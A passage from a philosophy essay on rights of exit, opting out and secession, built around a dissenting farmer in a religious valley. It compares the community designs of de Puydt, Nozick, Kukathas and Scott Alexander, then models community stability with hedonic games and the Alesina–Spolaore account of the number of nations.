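In the valley the two refusals would be nearly the same, since the tithe is both a tax and a religious duty. But the farmer could not give up all the protection she stopped paying for, because a flood wall that protects her neighbours also protects her. An earlier chapter of *Social Statics* would have had farmers rent their land from the nation, and Spencer never explained how a farmer could ignore a state that was also her landlord. He conceded that in a thoroughly vicious community the right to ignore the state would lead to anarchy, and he expected people to use it widely only once they hardly needed government. He dropped the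 chapter on this right from the revised edition of 1892.

The Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed a more orderly system in *Panarchy* (1860). Each community would open a Bureau of Political Membership, where adults would fill in a form naming the government they wanted, from absolute monarchy to anarchy. They would then obey its laws and pay its taxes, and could transfer to another after a minimum term, perhaps a year, for a small fee. De Puydt insisted that people could change governments without moving house, so Belgium's Catholics and Liberals could each have their own government at their own expense. Disputes between subjects of different governments would follow the principles that peaceful neighbouring states already used.

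Under de Puydt's proposal, a group too small to pay for the government it wanted would have to join an existing one until it had recruited enough members. So the farmer could not set up a government for herself alone, though she could probably transfer to the secular law of the surrounding country. De Puydt also accepted that everyone in a district has some common interests, and proposed to handle these roughly as a federation handles those of its member states. The water channel would be one of these common interests, so the farmer could not opt out of the rules for it.

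De Puydt thought a change of government affected only the person who made it. That is nearly true of opting out of the tithe, which affects others only through the lost revenue. It is plainly false of running a tractor on the holy day, if the valley wants a day on which no engine runs. His best evidence was that religious groups that had once burned each other's members now lived in the same towns under the same laws. But a state that none of the churches controlled made those laws, and his competing governments would still need such an authority to decide about the tractor.

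The economists James Buchanan (a different Buchanan from the philosopher of secession) and Roger Faith offered a later defence in a 1987 article on secession and the limits of taxation. They used the term "internal exit" to describe a group leaving a political unit without moving away and providing its own public services, and they examined how the threat of this affects taxes. Suppose the valley council collects 1,800 a year from each farm, spends 1,000 of it on services for that farm, and gives the rest to the temple. Twenty dissenting farms could provide themselves with the same services for 1,300 each, a little more than the council spends because they are few. If they have a right of internal exit, the council cannot charge them much more than 1,300 without losing them.

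Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of 'Internal Exit'*, found an error in Buchanan and Faith's original article, which had neglected how political separation affects markets and therefore private incomes. If separation also cost each dissenting farm 200 a year in trade, the council could still charge up to 1,500.

Buchanan and Faith presented internal exit as a form of secession, but other economists have since detached the idea from land. Trent MacDonald and Jason Potts did so in a 2016 paper, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Cryptosecession as Non-Territorial Exit from State-Based Taxation*. In their model, governments without territory compete for citizens, and fiscal exploitation shrinks and finally disappears as switching becomes easier. *The Political Economy of Non-Territorial Exit* (MacDonald 2019) explores "unbundling" the functions of government, so that a person might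 in principle get schooling from one provider and insurance from another. This would work well for the farmer's children's lessons but less well for her irrigation, because the water she takes from the channel leaves less for the farms below.

Of the three rights, opting out may damage the valley most, although it seems the mildest because no border moves and nobody has to leave. If the farm seceded, the council could still make a single law for the rest of the valley, but it can't do so for any part of the valley if everyone may opt out. Allen Buchanan argues similarly, about self-determination in general, that rearranging authority inside states could change our conception of the state more radically than secession, which mostly produces more states of the same kind.

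### The right to leave and the missing right to enter

Of the three, only exit has become a general human right of individuals. Article 12 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) applies this right to permanent emigration as well as travel, and says that a government may not make it depend on the traveller's purpose. It also entitles people to the necessary documents, usually a passport. A state may restrict departure only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Any restriction must also be proportionate and the least intrusive that would work, so a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she knows state secrets.

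The committee also requires states to protect these rights against private interference, so the government of the surrounding country could not excuse itself by saying that the farmer's family or congregation had kept her in the valley. The committee has repeatedly found violations where women needed a man's consent to leave a country.

The covenant contains no matching right to enter another country. Article 12 protects entry only to a person's "own country", which the committee reads as wider than the country of nationality. Elsewhere, admission is largely up to the receiving state. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) adds a right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution, but a farmer who leaves to avoid the tithe probably would not qualify as a refugee.

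This asymmetry arises only at the borders of states, because Article 12 also lets anyone lawfully in a country live anywhere in it, including any part of a federation. While the valley belongs to the larger country, the farmer can move anywhere in that country. If the valley became independent and she lost her old citizenship, she would need a foreign government's permission to settle an hour's drive away. A community that gains full self-determination can therefore weaken its own dissenters' exit right.

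Philosophers in the literature that Sam surveys disagree about whether a right to leave is worth having if no country has to let you in. David Miller defends the right to emigrate as a safeguard against tyranny, while Lea Ypi argues that it is inconsistent to let states restrict immigration but not emigration. Those who defend this difference often compare leaving a country with marriage, since a right to marry doesn't oblige any particular person to accept a proposal. But people can't live outside every country the way they can live unmarried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that anyone who leaves one state ends up under another, and so must appeal to some other state or be in enough need for it to accept her.

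The right to leave still has some value. If the farmer's own government forbids her to leave, she cannot use any invitation from abroad, and once it lifts the ban she needs only one. But people who offer exit as the individual's share of self-determination need more than this, because they argue that the farmer's freedom to go entitles the council to rule the valley without her agreement. That argument fails if no other place will take her, even if moving would be easy. Each state that turns her away may be acting within its rights, and outside asylum law she has little ground for complaint.

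### Founding a new community

Locke answered that people who leave could start again on empty land. People who found a new community don't need anyone's permission to join it, but they do need land, and states now claim almost all that is habitable. Either an existing community gives up territory, which is secession again, or some authority keeps land free for newcomers, as in Scott Alexander's design.

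Founders also need other people to join them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual freedoms of association include no positive right to associates. Its example is a girl excluded from the only chess club in town. She is free to start her own club, but people learn chess best from experienced players, and those players are in the club that excluded her. Similarly, the farmer might receive forty good hectares and still have no school, no market and nobody to help dig a channel. The right to found a community could be very valuable if three hundred other unbelievers left with her, but if she leaves alone, it guarantees her little more than a place to be alone.

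### Where exit leaves the regress

Quebec's government and the Cree each wanted to decide the political status of a place. The regress ends with a single person deciding it, as when the farmer declares the farm independent. If she moves to the city instead, she uses a different and weaker right, which lets her choose the political community she belongs to but leaves the valley with the territory and the power to make its law. Someone who offers her the right to leave as compensation for not being able to secede has stopped the regress at the valley, and still needs a reason for stopping it there.

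One fairly good reason to let individuals leave but not secede is that everyone can have a right to exit without needing anyone else's land, whereas secession changes the government of whoever else lives there. If the farmer's grown son still keeps the faith, her farm's independence would put him under her law, and by her own argument he could then secede with part of the farm. But the same reason counts against larger groups. It implies that the Cree don't need their homeland as long as they are free to move to Ontario. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why a people may keep its land when a person must leave hers behind. They might appeal to a culture that depends on the place, or to an old injustice, but then they are again deciding which groups have a claim to territory.

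The farmer's more basic objection is that the territory doesn't belong to the valley, so letting her go "without taking territory" makes no sense. If her family cleared the fields before anyone built the temple, she can say that independence takes nothing from the valley and that the council never had the right to govern her land. Her deed doesn't prove this, since it rests on valley law, but the council can't simply assume that its authority is valid either. Tomasi raises a related doubt when he asks when, if ever, a liberal state that recognises private property has a valid claim to property.

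The main theories of secession are of limited help here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they lack a complete theory of territorial rights. Wellman bases a state's claim to territory on whether it performs the functions of a state there. That favours the valley over a farm that could not run courts or keep order, but it might equally favour the surrounding country over the valley. Margaret Moore assigns territorial rights to people who share a political identity, have a history of cooperation, are willing and able to govern themselves, and occupy the place justly. The valley may well qualify. A lone farmer does not, though her family may occupy its land as justly as anyone.

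A defender of exit can reply that the right to leave doesn't depend on who has title to the valley. Nobody should be held on the land by force, whoever should govern it, and if the farmer turns out to have the better claim, she can have the farm as well. This seems right, and it makes exit a sensible minimum while people argue about territory. But it also leaves the dispute about the land unsettled, so the land will usually stay with whoever already controls it.

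Those in control may then find it convenient that others are free to go. Matthew Lister notes that many major self-determination movements of the past century ended in forced or semi-forced transfers of people, and argues that certain leading theories of secession would make such transfers almost inevitable in practice, although their proponents don't endorse them. A council that wanted the farm could make life there unpleasant and remind the farmer of her right to leave. Article 12 also protects her here, because the Human Rights Committee reads it as including a right to remain in one's own country and as forbidding mass expulsion and forced displacement within a country. A government that used exit to get rid of its dissenters could therefore breach the same article that guarantees their freedom to go.

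## Three designs for a world of communities anyone may leave

In the valley, the farmer's right to leave was of little use unless another place would take her, and no other place had to. Robert Nozick, Chandran Kukathas and Scott Alexander each described a society built around the freedom to leave, with many communities to choose from. All three would let communities keep rules that most liberals dislike, but they disagree about who, if anyone, should make sure that people can leave.

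### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick presents his design in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rest of the book defends a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Nozick worried that such a state was too dull to inspire anybody, and he asked what the best possible world would be like. The best world for one person won't be the best for another, so he devised a thought experiment to find worlds that are best for everyone who lives in them.

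In Nozick's thought experiment, you imagine any world you would like to live in, with any inhabitants, who then have the same power as you. Each of them may stay, or may imagine a different world and go to live there, and the inhabitants of that world may do the same. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its rational inhabitants may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and that they believe would also be stable. Nozick realised that this definition is circular, but Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers the circularity harmless.

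You can't use this power to make yourself an absolute monarch, because your subjects would imagine the same world without you and move there. Any group of members who would all do better on their own would leave too, so a stable association contains no such group. Nozick also forbids you to imagine people designed so that their strongest wish is to live in your world or to obey you.

He then argues that everyone in a stable association receives their marginal contribution, which is what the others gain by having them there. Suppose nine people on a boat land fish worth 900 a day, and would land 1,050 with you aboard. The crew would lose by paying you more than 150. If it offers you only 100, an identical crew would gain by offering 120, another by offering 140, and so on up to 150. The crews can't agree to keep your pay down, because you can always imagine another crew.

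Nozick allows that members may unanimously prefer another rule, such as equal shares, in which case anyone who dissents will move away. He also thinks people can gain more from an association than the others give up for them, since people can be good company without sacrificing anything. He therefore expects nobody to choose a world of mediocre admirers.

Nozick called the argument intuitive, but it doesn't hold for every kind of work. If a boat needs two people to sail it and brings in 100 a day, the whole 100 is lost if either leaves. Each person's marginal contribution is therefore 100, but they have only 100 to divide. Nozick also left open whether any stable association has to exist.

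Exit works so well in the model because people lose nothing by leaving, always have somewhere to go, and never run short of land. People who leave an imagined world take nothing from those who stay and can set up their own government wherever they arrive. They therefore get everything the farmer wanted from secession without dividing anybody's territory.

### From imagined worlds to real communities

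Nozick lists several ways the real world differs from the model. People cannot create the companions they want, so someone may find too few others who share their taste in communities. Real communities interfere with each other, and they need defence, foreign relations and a way to settle disputes. Finding out about other places and moving there costs money. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

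Bader shows that the argument fails when people lose something by moving or are coerced into staying. In the model, if nobody wants to leave an association, its members cannot think of a better one. In the real world, people may stay because they would lose more than they gained by moving, or because someone is stopping them. The same families could live in a village for two centuries without any of them thinking it the best place to live. Nozick doubted that we should try to satisfy as many of the model's conditions as we can, since satisfying most of them may be worse than a quite different arrangement.

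He therefore gave separate arguments for what he called the framework, a society of many communities that people may enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and try to reshape. People differ too much, he thought, for one way of life to suit them all. He listed many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Yogi Berra, and invited readers to describe the society that would be best for every one of them. Even people who share values weigh them differently. And even if one society were best for everyone, nobody could work out in advance what it would be. He thought it more sensible to let people try many communities and leave or change the ones they disliked, so that the better ones would survive and others would copy them.

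These are good arguments for variety, but Nozick wanted them to support the minimal state in particular, and Bader concludes that they don't. A state that taxed people to cover moving costs might well sort good communities from bad ones more reliably than a minimal state would, because fewer people would stay in bad ones for lack of money. Nozick would object that the tax violates property rights, but he meant this part of the book to stand without his theory of rights.

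Within the framework, a community may do many things that the minimal state may not, such as ban books, regulate its members' sex lives or make them share their incomes. A kibbutz may require members to give up their own earnings if they want to stay, yet Nozick holds that a nation must let people opt out of a similar scheme. His first reason is that people in a face-to-face community cannot avoid seeing others break the rules, whereas people in a nation can know it happens without having to see it. His second is that the members of a small community can own its land jointly, which the citizens of a nation do not.

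Joint ownership seems the better reason, but it doesn't cover an ordinary village, where people own separate plots along a public road. Nozick asks whether the majority there may ban nudity in the street, ban hand-holding by racially mixed couples, or make everyone wear a badge proving they have given to the poor. He asks where the majority would get such a right, and admits that he cannot solve the problem.

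He has no such difficulty with a town owned by one person. In a footnote he writes that people who choose to move to a private town, or later to remain there, have no right to a say in running it unless the owner's procedures give them one. So a town run by its landlord has the same standing in his framework as a town that governs itself by vote, if the landlord acquired the land fairly.

Nozick saw that telling people not to join a community is fairer than telling them to leave after they have spent most of their lives there. He proposed that people could insist, when joining, on a contract that would compensate them if the community later changed its rules, and they could use the money to move. This protects people who choose a community as adults, but the farmer was born in the valley and never had the chance to negotiate a contract.

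The framework has a central authority, whose main job is to stop communities from invading one another. It also settles disputes between them and enforces each individual's right to leave. Nozick admits that enforcing this right would be complicated, since someone may have promised to work in the community in return for an education, or may be abandoning a family or fleeing a punishment. He doesn't say how the authority should decide such cases, or what people may take with them when they leave. He also says that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, so they could sign away their right to leave.

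### Kukathas and the freedom to live by conscience

Nozick's model depends on bargaining, whereas Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, started from cultural diversity and made freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the title compares society to a sea and its associations to islands. The society is liberal because people may form associations and move between them, though the associations themselves need not be liberal.

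Kukathas regards conscience as the most important human motive. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), he means that people think conscience ought to guide them, even if they don't always follow it. Acting against it is painful, and some people would rather die than do so. He therefore thinks that nobody should force others to act against their consciences, even mistaken ones. Mises Review objects that, on Thomas Aquinas's view, someone who follows a mistaken conscience also does wrong, unless the mistake was unavoidable. That is a fair point about the person's conduct, but it doesn't show that a government may correct the conduct by force, which Kukathas denies.

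Many liberals would say that people are not really free to follow their beliefs until they have had a chance to examine them. Kukathas answers with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his own locality and can hardly evaluate what he believes. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that this man may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his view of the world. The example is persuasive for the fisherman, but it would be less persuasive for a daughter of his who disliked the village.

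This view puts Kukathas at odds with theorists who support special rights for cultural minorities. The most influential of them, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, values autonomy, the freedom to assess and revise one's own aims, and thinks cultures matter because they give people the context they need to make choices. He therefore supports rights that protect minority cultures, but would not let those cultures restrict religious freedom or deny girls an education. Kukathas disagrees on both points. He would say a minority had no right to public money to keep its language alive, though Kymlicka might well support the funding. He would also leave the minority alone if it took its daughters out of school at ten, which Kymlicka would oppose.

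Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, traces Kukathas's rejection of group rights to his view that people in a diverse society share too few values for special cultural rights ever to win enough agreement. For Kukathas, only individuals have rights, above all the rights to associate and to leave, and a community keeps its authority over people only while they remain members.

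Kukathas's right of exit is only formal, which means that nobody may use force to stop a person from leaving. One of his examples is Fatima, a wife and mother who has accepted her role in her village and doesn't want to live anywhere else. He considers her free to leave even if she doesn't know that she could. He also holds that having a lot to lose by leaving does not make anyone less free to do so. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, respond with an invented woman called Meliha, who also doesn't know that she could leave but finds her community's way of life outrageous. Meliha spends her life acting against her conscience, although nobody forces her to stay.

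### Why Kukathas would not appoint an enforcer

According to Fagan, Kukathas tolerates communities in his 2003 book only as long as they don't obstruct their members' right to leave. In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), Kukathas asks who may act when a community does obstruct that right. He imagines two societies that both forbid initiating force against other people or their property.

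In the Federation of Liberty, people may use force only to defend themselves and their property. A community inside it may reject freedom, hold members against their will or even keep slaves, and outsiders may not enter by force to stop it. But the community has no right to keep anyone. If a captive escapes, other people may shelter her, and nobody has to send her back. She may also appoint an agent to defend her from outside, but a would-be agent may not force his way in to find out whether anybody needs one.

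In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may intervene to stop aggression wherever it occurs, and every community needs its members' consent. Kukathas thinks the Hutterites, a religious group that denies its members private property, could not operate there. An aboriginal community that did not recognise the principle of liberty could operate only if all its members willingly accepted its terms. An authority would also need the final say on what counts as aggression and who may intervene, and Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture it and impose their own idea of liberty on everyone else.

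He chooses the Federation but concedes that the choice is not a happy one. He fears that a power strong enough to do good may not do it, and he points out, in an evident reference to Lincoln, that the best-known defender of a union would have preserved slavery to save that union. This fear is reasonable, but his choice leaves the Federation's weakest members entirely dependent on their own ability to escape or get a message out, and the people holding them can prevent both.

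Kukathas says no third arrangement is possible. The libertarian writer J. C. Lester disputes his argument that a monopoly legal system is inevitable, and denies that the Federation is libertarian. A possible third arrangement is an authority that lets anyone leave their community and otherwise leaves communities alone. It would need less power than the Union's court, because it would not have to decide whether a tithe or a dress code violates liberty. Kukathas could reply that it would still have to enter communities, judge who was being held there, and be stronger than all of them.

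### Alexander's archipelago

Alexander chose an authority of roughly that kind. His design comes from a June 2014 blog post, which appears as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He begins with a difficulty in the liberal rule that people may do whatever doesn't harm others. A tobacco billboard doesn't directly injure anyone, but it may lead more people to smoke. When Alexander was on a diet, he gave in every time his colleagues had an open box of doughnuts. But if governments may act against indirect harms like these, every group can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society, and the old struggles for control return, with one side wanting to ban gay marriage and the other wanting to ban religious schools.

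His solution is to let each group act on its own view of such harms in its own territory. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers directions and a free galleon to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives can ban sexual deviancy, and dieters can ban doughnuts from the doctors' lounge. Most colonies have a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, and they admit only people who agree with it. The government may be anything from a direct democracy to an absolute monarchy.

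The wizard then joins the colonies under a government called UniGov. It forbids them to make war on one another and keeps an army to stop any that try. It deals with spillovers, such as carbon emissions from one community that would flood or overheat another. Each community also decides how much information it receives from the others, and UniGov blocks unwanted media. For example, nobody may import televisions into a community that wants to live without modern technology.

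UniGov's most important task is to look after children, and the least it can do for them is enforce freedom of movement. Alexander imagines conservative Christians whose daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She asks to leave at a UniGov embassy and flies out the next day at UniGov's expense. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns their city and salts their fields. Alexander is obviously joking about the salt, but he wants the threat to be overwhelming. Carried out literally, it would also harm everyone else in the city who hoped to leave.

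UniGov rules the capital itself and admits anyone who wants to live there, which provides the right of entry that the farmer lacked under international law. Other communities may refuse immigrants, but a person whom they all turn away can live in the capital or recruit enough companions to qualify for a ship.

Alexander notes that his design resembles Nozick's utopia and calls UniGov an almost perfect night-watchman state, apart from its rules on children and a tax on people who leave after benefiting from a community's schools. That description leaves out spillovers such as carbon and televisions. UniGov has to decide which spillovers count as harm, and carbon is one of the easier cases. Suppose one island legalises a drug and teenagers from the next island sail over at weekends to buy it. The second island will call this harm, while the first will call it trade. Communities would continue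 the arguments about indirect harm that Alexander wanted to end, though probably fewer of them.

He hopes that the freedom to leave would also improve the communities people stay in. If factory workers can leave for a commune at any time, their employers may have to let them form a union. He mentions Jews who left eastern Europe for America, black Americans who moved north and gay people who moved to friendlier cities.

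### Alexander's doubts about how many would go

In the same essay, Alexander repeats a criticism he once made of political reactionaries who treated exit rights as a cure for bad government, which is that few people use the exit rights they already have. Americans can buy a fairly cheap passport, live wherever another country will admit them and give up their citizenship. Canada is nearby, English-speaking and equally developed, and many Americans say they prefer its policies, yet almost none move there. Moving between American states is easier still, and the states differ on taxes, crime, education and guns. But few people move for such reasons, apart from a small campaign called the Free State Project, and the states don't seem to have changed their policies to attract them.

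His explanation is that people have property, friends, families and jobs where they live. Those who go abroad must also obtain citizenship, adapt to a new culture and often learn a language. The people who still move are very poor refugees, who have nothing to lose, and very rich people, whose money is already in tax shelters. Neither group gives governments much reason to compete.

With UniGov's free ticket and open capital, people who left wouldn't have to pay a fare or find a community that would admit them, but they would still lose their friends and jobs. Still, the American evidence may show less than Alexander suggests. The people in his historical examples did leave in large numbers, because they faced persecution or severe discrimination. Perhaps most Americans stay because the difference between Ohio and Ontario isn't worth giving up a house and friends. If so, exit protects people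 fairly well against the worst treatment but poorly against ordinary bad government, since a community can mistreat its members as long as staying is less painful for them than leaving.

Alexander concedes that the world has no empty frontier, and he treats the archipelago as a pure case against which to compare societies. For the present he recommends smaller steps, such as letting a conservative Christian law school in Canada set its own rules for students and leaving alone people who want to build towns at sea. He also hopes that people will increasingly live among chosen subcultures, many of them online. This resembles de Puydt's panarchy more than the archipelago, because people could change their associates without moving house.

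### How the designs differ in practice

| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may form a community | Anyone who can find willing members and land | Anyone, with no test of whether every member consents | Any group large enough to sustain a colony |
| What it may impose | What members agree to by contract, or what the landowner requires | Almost anything, including practices liberals condemn | What its government decides, within UniGov's rules on children |
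| Who enforces exit | A central authority, which may have to weigh what leavers owe | Leavers themselves and any agents they appoint | UniGov, with embassies, free transport and an army |
| What the central authority may do | Prevent invasion, settle disputes and protect exit | No authority has the final say | Stop wars, spillovers and unwanted media, collect taxes and protect exit |
| Whether groups have rights of their own | Only rights that individuals pass on to them | None | In effect yes, against other communities |

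Suppose the valley council locks the farmer in. Nozick's authority should make the council let her out, though it might first ask whether she had promised to stay in return for her schooling. If she had permanently signed away her freedom, Nozick would apparently hold her to it. In a note to his 2009 paper, Kukathas suggests that nobody can give up the right to liberty in this way, so a person who sold himself into slavery could stop serving and would owe only compensation. But in the Federation, only agents she had appointed could enter the valley to free her, and she would have to contact them while locked in. Kukathas gives the farmer a stronger right to leave than Nozick does, but much less help in using it. UniGov would fly her out, apparently regardless of what she had signed.

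Suppose instead that a radio station in the city broadcasts descriptions of city life into the valley. In Kukathas's Federation, the station may transmit and the council may jam the signal. Nozick counts ignorance of the alternatives among the framework's problems but offers no general rule about it. UniGov would silence the station if the valley's council objected, and the objection would count for everyone there, including the farmer, who might like to listen. Alexander never describes this power to object as a group right, but it works like one, because the community holds it and no single member can waive it.

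None of the designs guarantees the farmer a vote. Nozick's community may belong to a landlord, Kukathas's may obey whichever elders its members tolerate, and Alexander's may have a king. Each design protects communities from outside interference but doesn't require them to govern themselves in any ordinary sense. If self-determination means that a people decides together how to live, all three protect something weaker, which is each person's freedom to stay under a community's rulers or leave.

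### Which communities count, and who says so

Kymlicka calls the liberal ideal a society of free and equal individuals. Kukathas reports in *Multiculturalism as Fairness* that Kymlicka says most people would take the relevant society to be their nation. That answer stops the regress at nations, but someone has to decide which groups are nations. The three designs avoid this question by giving groups no claim based on being a people.

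Nozick recognises individuals and what they own. A community's authority comes from its members' contracts and its title to land, so it makes no difference whether Quebeckers or the Cree are a people. Quebec in 1995 had many separate landowners, and a majority vote could not have made them joint owners. The Cree might have qualified as joint owners of their territory, depending on whether Canada had any right to transfer it to Quebec and whether the 1975 agreement was a fair exchange. The dispute about peoples would have become a dispute about title, which a court can at least hear, but the two sides disagreed about title as well. Nozick's unanswered question about the majority in villages with public roads is the same regress on a smaller scale.

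In Kukathas's archipelago, nobody has the job of recognising communities. Kukathas describes a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. A small group inside a larger one has authority over whoever accepts it, and a still smaller group inside that one may have it too. This regress can continue as far as people like, and it does no damage until groups want more than to live in their own way, as when Quebec and the Cree claimed the same territory. The Federation has no final judge, so if persuasion failed, the land would probably go to the stronger side. Kukathas accepts that some authorities may have enormous power in practice, though none has a right to rule the others.

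Alexander's UniGov recognises a group as a community if it has enough people for a self-sustaining colony. This minimum size has a practical reason, and people who fall short can recruit more members or live in the capital. Dissenters inside a community get a ship rather than a share of the island, so their claim never competes with the community's claim to its land. This works until the empty islands run out. UniGov must then either tell new groups to join existing communities or divide somebody's territory, and to divide it fairly it would have to decide which groups deserve land.

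The design also assumes that every community begins with volunteers on unoccupied land, so it offers little to a people like the Cree, whose homeland already lay within the borders of a state founded by others.

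## Whether universal exit produces a stable settlement

If every community lets its members leave and some authority enforces this, nobody disputes that the farmer decides whether she stays in the valley. Universal exit therefore settles who has authority, at least over leaving. Whether people would ever stop moving is a separate question, because even if they all agree on who makes each decision, their decisions can keep undoing one another.

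Someone who only wants to end disputes about peoplehood may not mind if people keep moving between associations. Nozick wanted a stable association, which no member would leave for another, but left open whether such an association must exist. Economists have studied a similar question about a fixed set of people, where nobody can imagine new people into existence or duplicate existing ones. For some sets of people, no stable arrangement exists.

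### Four tests of stability

The simplest model of this kind is what economists call a hedonic game. It has a fixed set of people, each of whom ranks the communities they could belong to by who else would be in them. They don't care how everybody else lives. An outcome puts each person in exactly one community, and someone living alone counts as a community of one. *Testing Stability Properties in Graphical Hedonic Games* (2018) defines four tests that an outcome may pass:

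| Test | An outcome passes if |
|---|---|
| Nash stability | No single person would rather live alone or in another existing community, whether or not its members want them |
| Individual stability | No single person would rather move somewhere that nobody already there would object to |
| Contractual individual stability | No single person would rather make a move that nobody in the old community or the new one would object to |
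| Core stability | No set of people would all rather form a new community together |

Here people object to a move only if it leaves them worse off.

Which stability test matters depends on what rights people have. Nash stability applies if newcomers need nobody's permission to join. Individual stability applies if communities may turn immigrants away, as most of Alexander's may. Core stability matters when people can leave together and found a new community, as Alexander's colonists do when they collect a ship. Contractual individual stability applies when members need permission to leave, a requirement that an exit right rules out.

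The three single-person tests come from a 2002 article by Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) explains that every Nash stable outcome is individually stable, and every individually stable outcome is contractually individually stable. Core stability and Nash stability don't imply each other. For example, four people in four different towns might all gain by founding a fifth together, although none would gain by moving there alone.

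### A neighbour who wants to be alone

Suppose A wants to live with B, and B wants to live alone. If they live apart, A moves in with B. If they live together, B moves out. With free entry, neither arrangement is Nash stable, so this cycle repeats indefinitely.

A right to refuse entry solves this by letting B turn A away. They then live apart, and the arrangement is both individually stable and core stable. A is disappointed, but no arrangement could have pleased them both. An exit right therefore gives B very little unless B can also keep people out. B could find refuge in a colony that refused immigrants, but not in Alexander's capital, which admits everyone.

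B would be even worse off if the consent rules were reversed. *Stable marriage and roommate problems with individual-based stability* (2012) describes contractual Nash stability, under which newcomers need no permission but nobody may leave a community if that makes the others in it worse off. This rule also produces a stable outcome, with A living in B's house and B unable to leave, so an arrangement can be stable and still be bad.

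### Three households that never settle

Now take three households, and write 12 for a community of households 1 and 2. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Household 1: 12, 13, alone, 123
- Household 2: 23, 12, alone, 123
- Household 3: 13, 23, alone, 123

Each household wants one partner, and nobody wants all three together. But household 1 would most like to live with 2, who would rather have 3, who would rather have 1. They can arrange themselves in five ways:

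| Arrangement | Who breaks away | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All three alone | Any two | Both would rather have a partner |
| All three together | Any household | Each would rather live alone |
| 12, with 3 alone | 2 and 3, to form 23 | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 2 to nobody |
| 23, with 1 alone | 1 and 3, to form 13 | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers 3 to nobody |
| 13, with 2 alone | 1 and 2, to form 12 | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers 1 to nobody |

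None of the five ways to group the three households is core stable. Households 1 and 2 pair up, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, with a different household left alone each time. A right to refuse entry doesn't help in this case, because the household being joined always welcomes the newcomer, as household 3 does when household 2 leaves household 1 for it.

Letting the households pay one another doesn't make the settlement stable either. Suppose living with its first choice is worth 3 to a household and living with its second choice is worth 2, while living alone is worth nothing and all three living together is worse than that. Every pair contains one household with its first choice and one with its second, so each pair has 5 to divide. However they divide it, one of them gets 2.5 or less. The household left out can offer that one 2.6 and keep 2.4, which is better than living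 alone. The household that is now alone can then do the same.

Stability returns if leavers need the consent of those they leave. In the pair 12, household 2 wants to join 3, but household 1 refuses because it would end up alone. Household 1 already has its first choice, and household 3 doesn't want to join them. So 12 is contractually individually stable, and by the same reasoning so are 23 and 13. Which pair lasts depends on which formed first.

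*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* cites a 2004 proof by Coralio Ballester that every hedonic game has at least one outcome of this kind. Under this rule, each move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so people can never return to an earlier arrangement. Since the number of possible arrangements is finite (115,975 for ten people), they must eventually stop at such an outcome.

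But household 2 now lives with household 1 because household 1 won't let it leave. The Human Rights Committee has condemned a similar veto by husbands over their wives' travel. In this example, no arrangement of the three households is stable if each has an unconditional right to leave.

How much this matters in a large world depends on whether people are replaceable. Suppose each household has a double, with the same tastes and equally acceptable to everyone else. The six households can then form three pairs, 12, 23 and 13, with nobody left alone. The 2 that lives with a 1 would prefer a 3, but one of the 3s already has its first choice, and the other already lives with a 2 and would gain nothing by swapping, so nobody moves. Among billions of people, those who want a certain sort of neighbour, such as someone who will help run a secular school, can probably find a near equivalent, but those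 who want to live with their own sister can't.

A stable settlement is also more likely when people care more about a community's rules than about who its members are. *Experiments on the Dynamics of Community Formation* (Robbett, 2011) reviews economic models in which people gain from living in larger groups but disagree about policy. When the disagreement lies along a single scale, such as from low taxes to high, these models commonly have a stable and efficient arrangement in which people near each other on the scale live together. Cycles like that of the three households are most likely when people care a great deal about particular companions who don't feel the same about them.

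### The number of communities

Hedonic games leave out the cost of running a community. That cost is central to the best-known economic model of borders, from Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). Large countries spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but small ones have fewer disagreements about what government should do.

In the model, the world is a line of length 1, and people live evenly along it. Each country has one government, somewhere on the line. A person's position stands for both where they live and what they want, so living far from the government also means disliking its policies. Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, writes a resident's wellbeing as

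*g*(1 − *al*) + *y* − *t*

where *g* is the benefit of having a government right beside you, *l* is your distance from it, *a* is the rate at which distance reduces the benefit, *y* is your private income and *t* is your tax. Each government costs a fixed amount *k*, however many people it serves, and its residents share the cost equally.

To find the efficient number of countries, divide the line into *N* equal countries with a government in the middle of each. Each country is 1/*N* long, so nobody lives more than 1/(2*N*) from the government, and the average distance is 1/(4*N*). The average person therefore loses *ga*/(4*N*) to distance. The governments together cost *Nk*, which is also the average tax, because the whole population counts as 1. The best number of countries is the one that makes the total,

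*ga*/(4*N*) + *Nk*,

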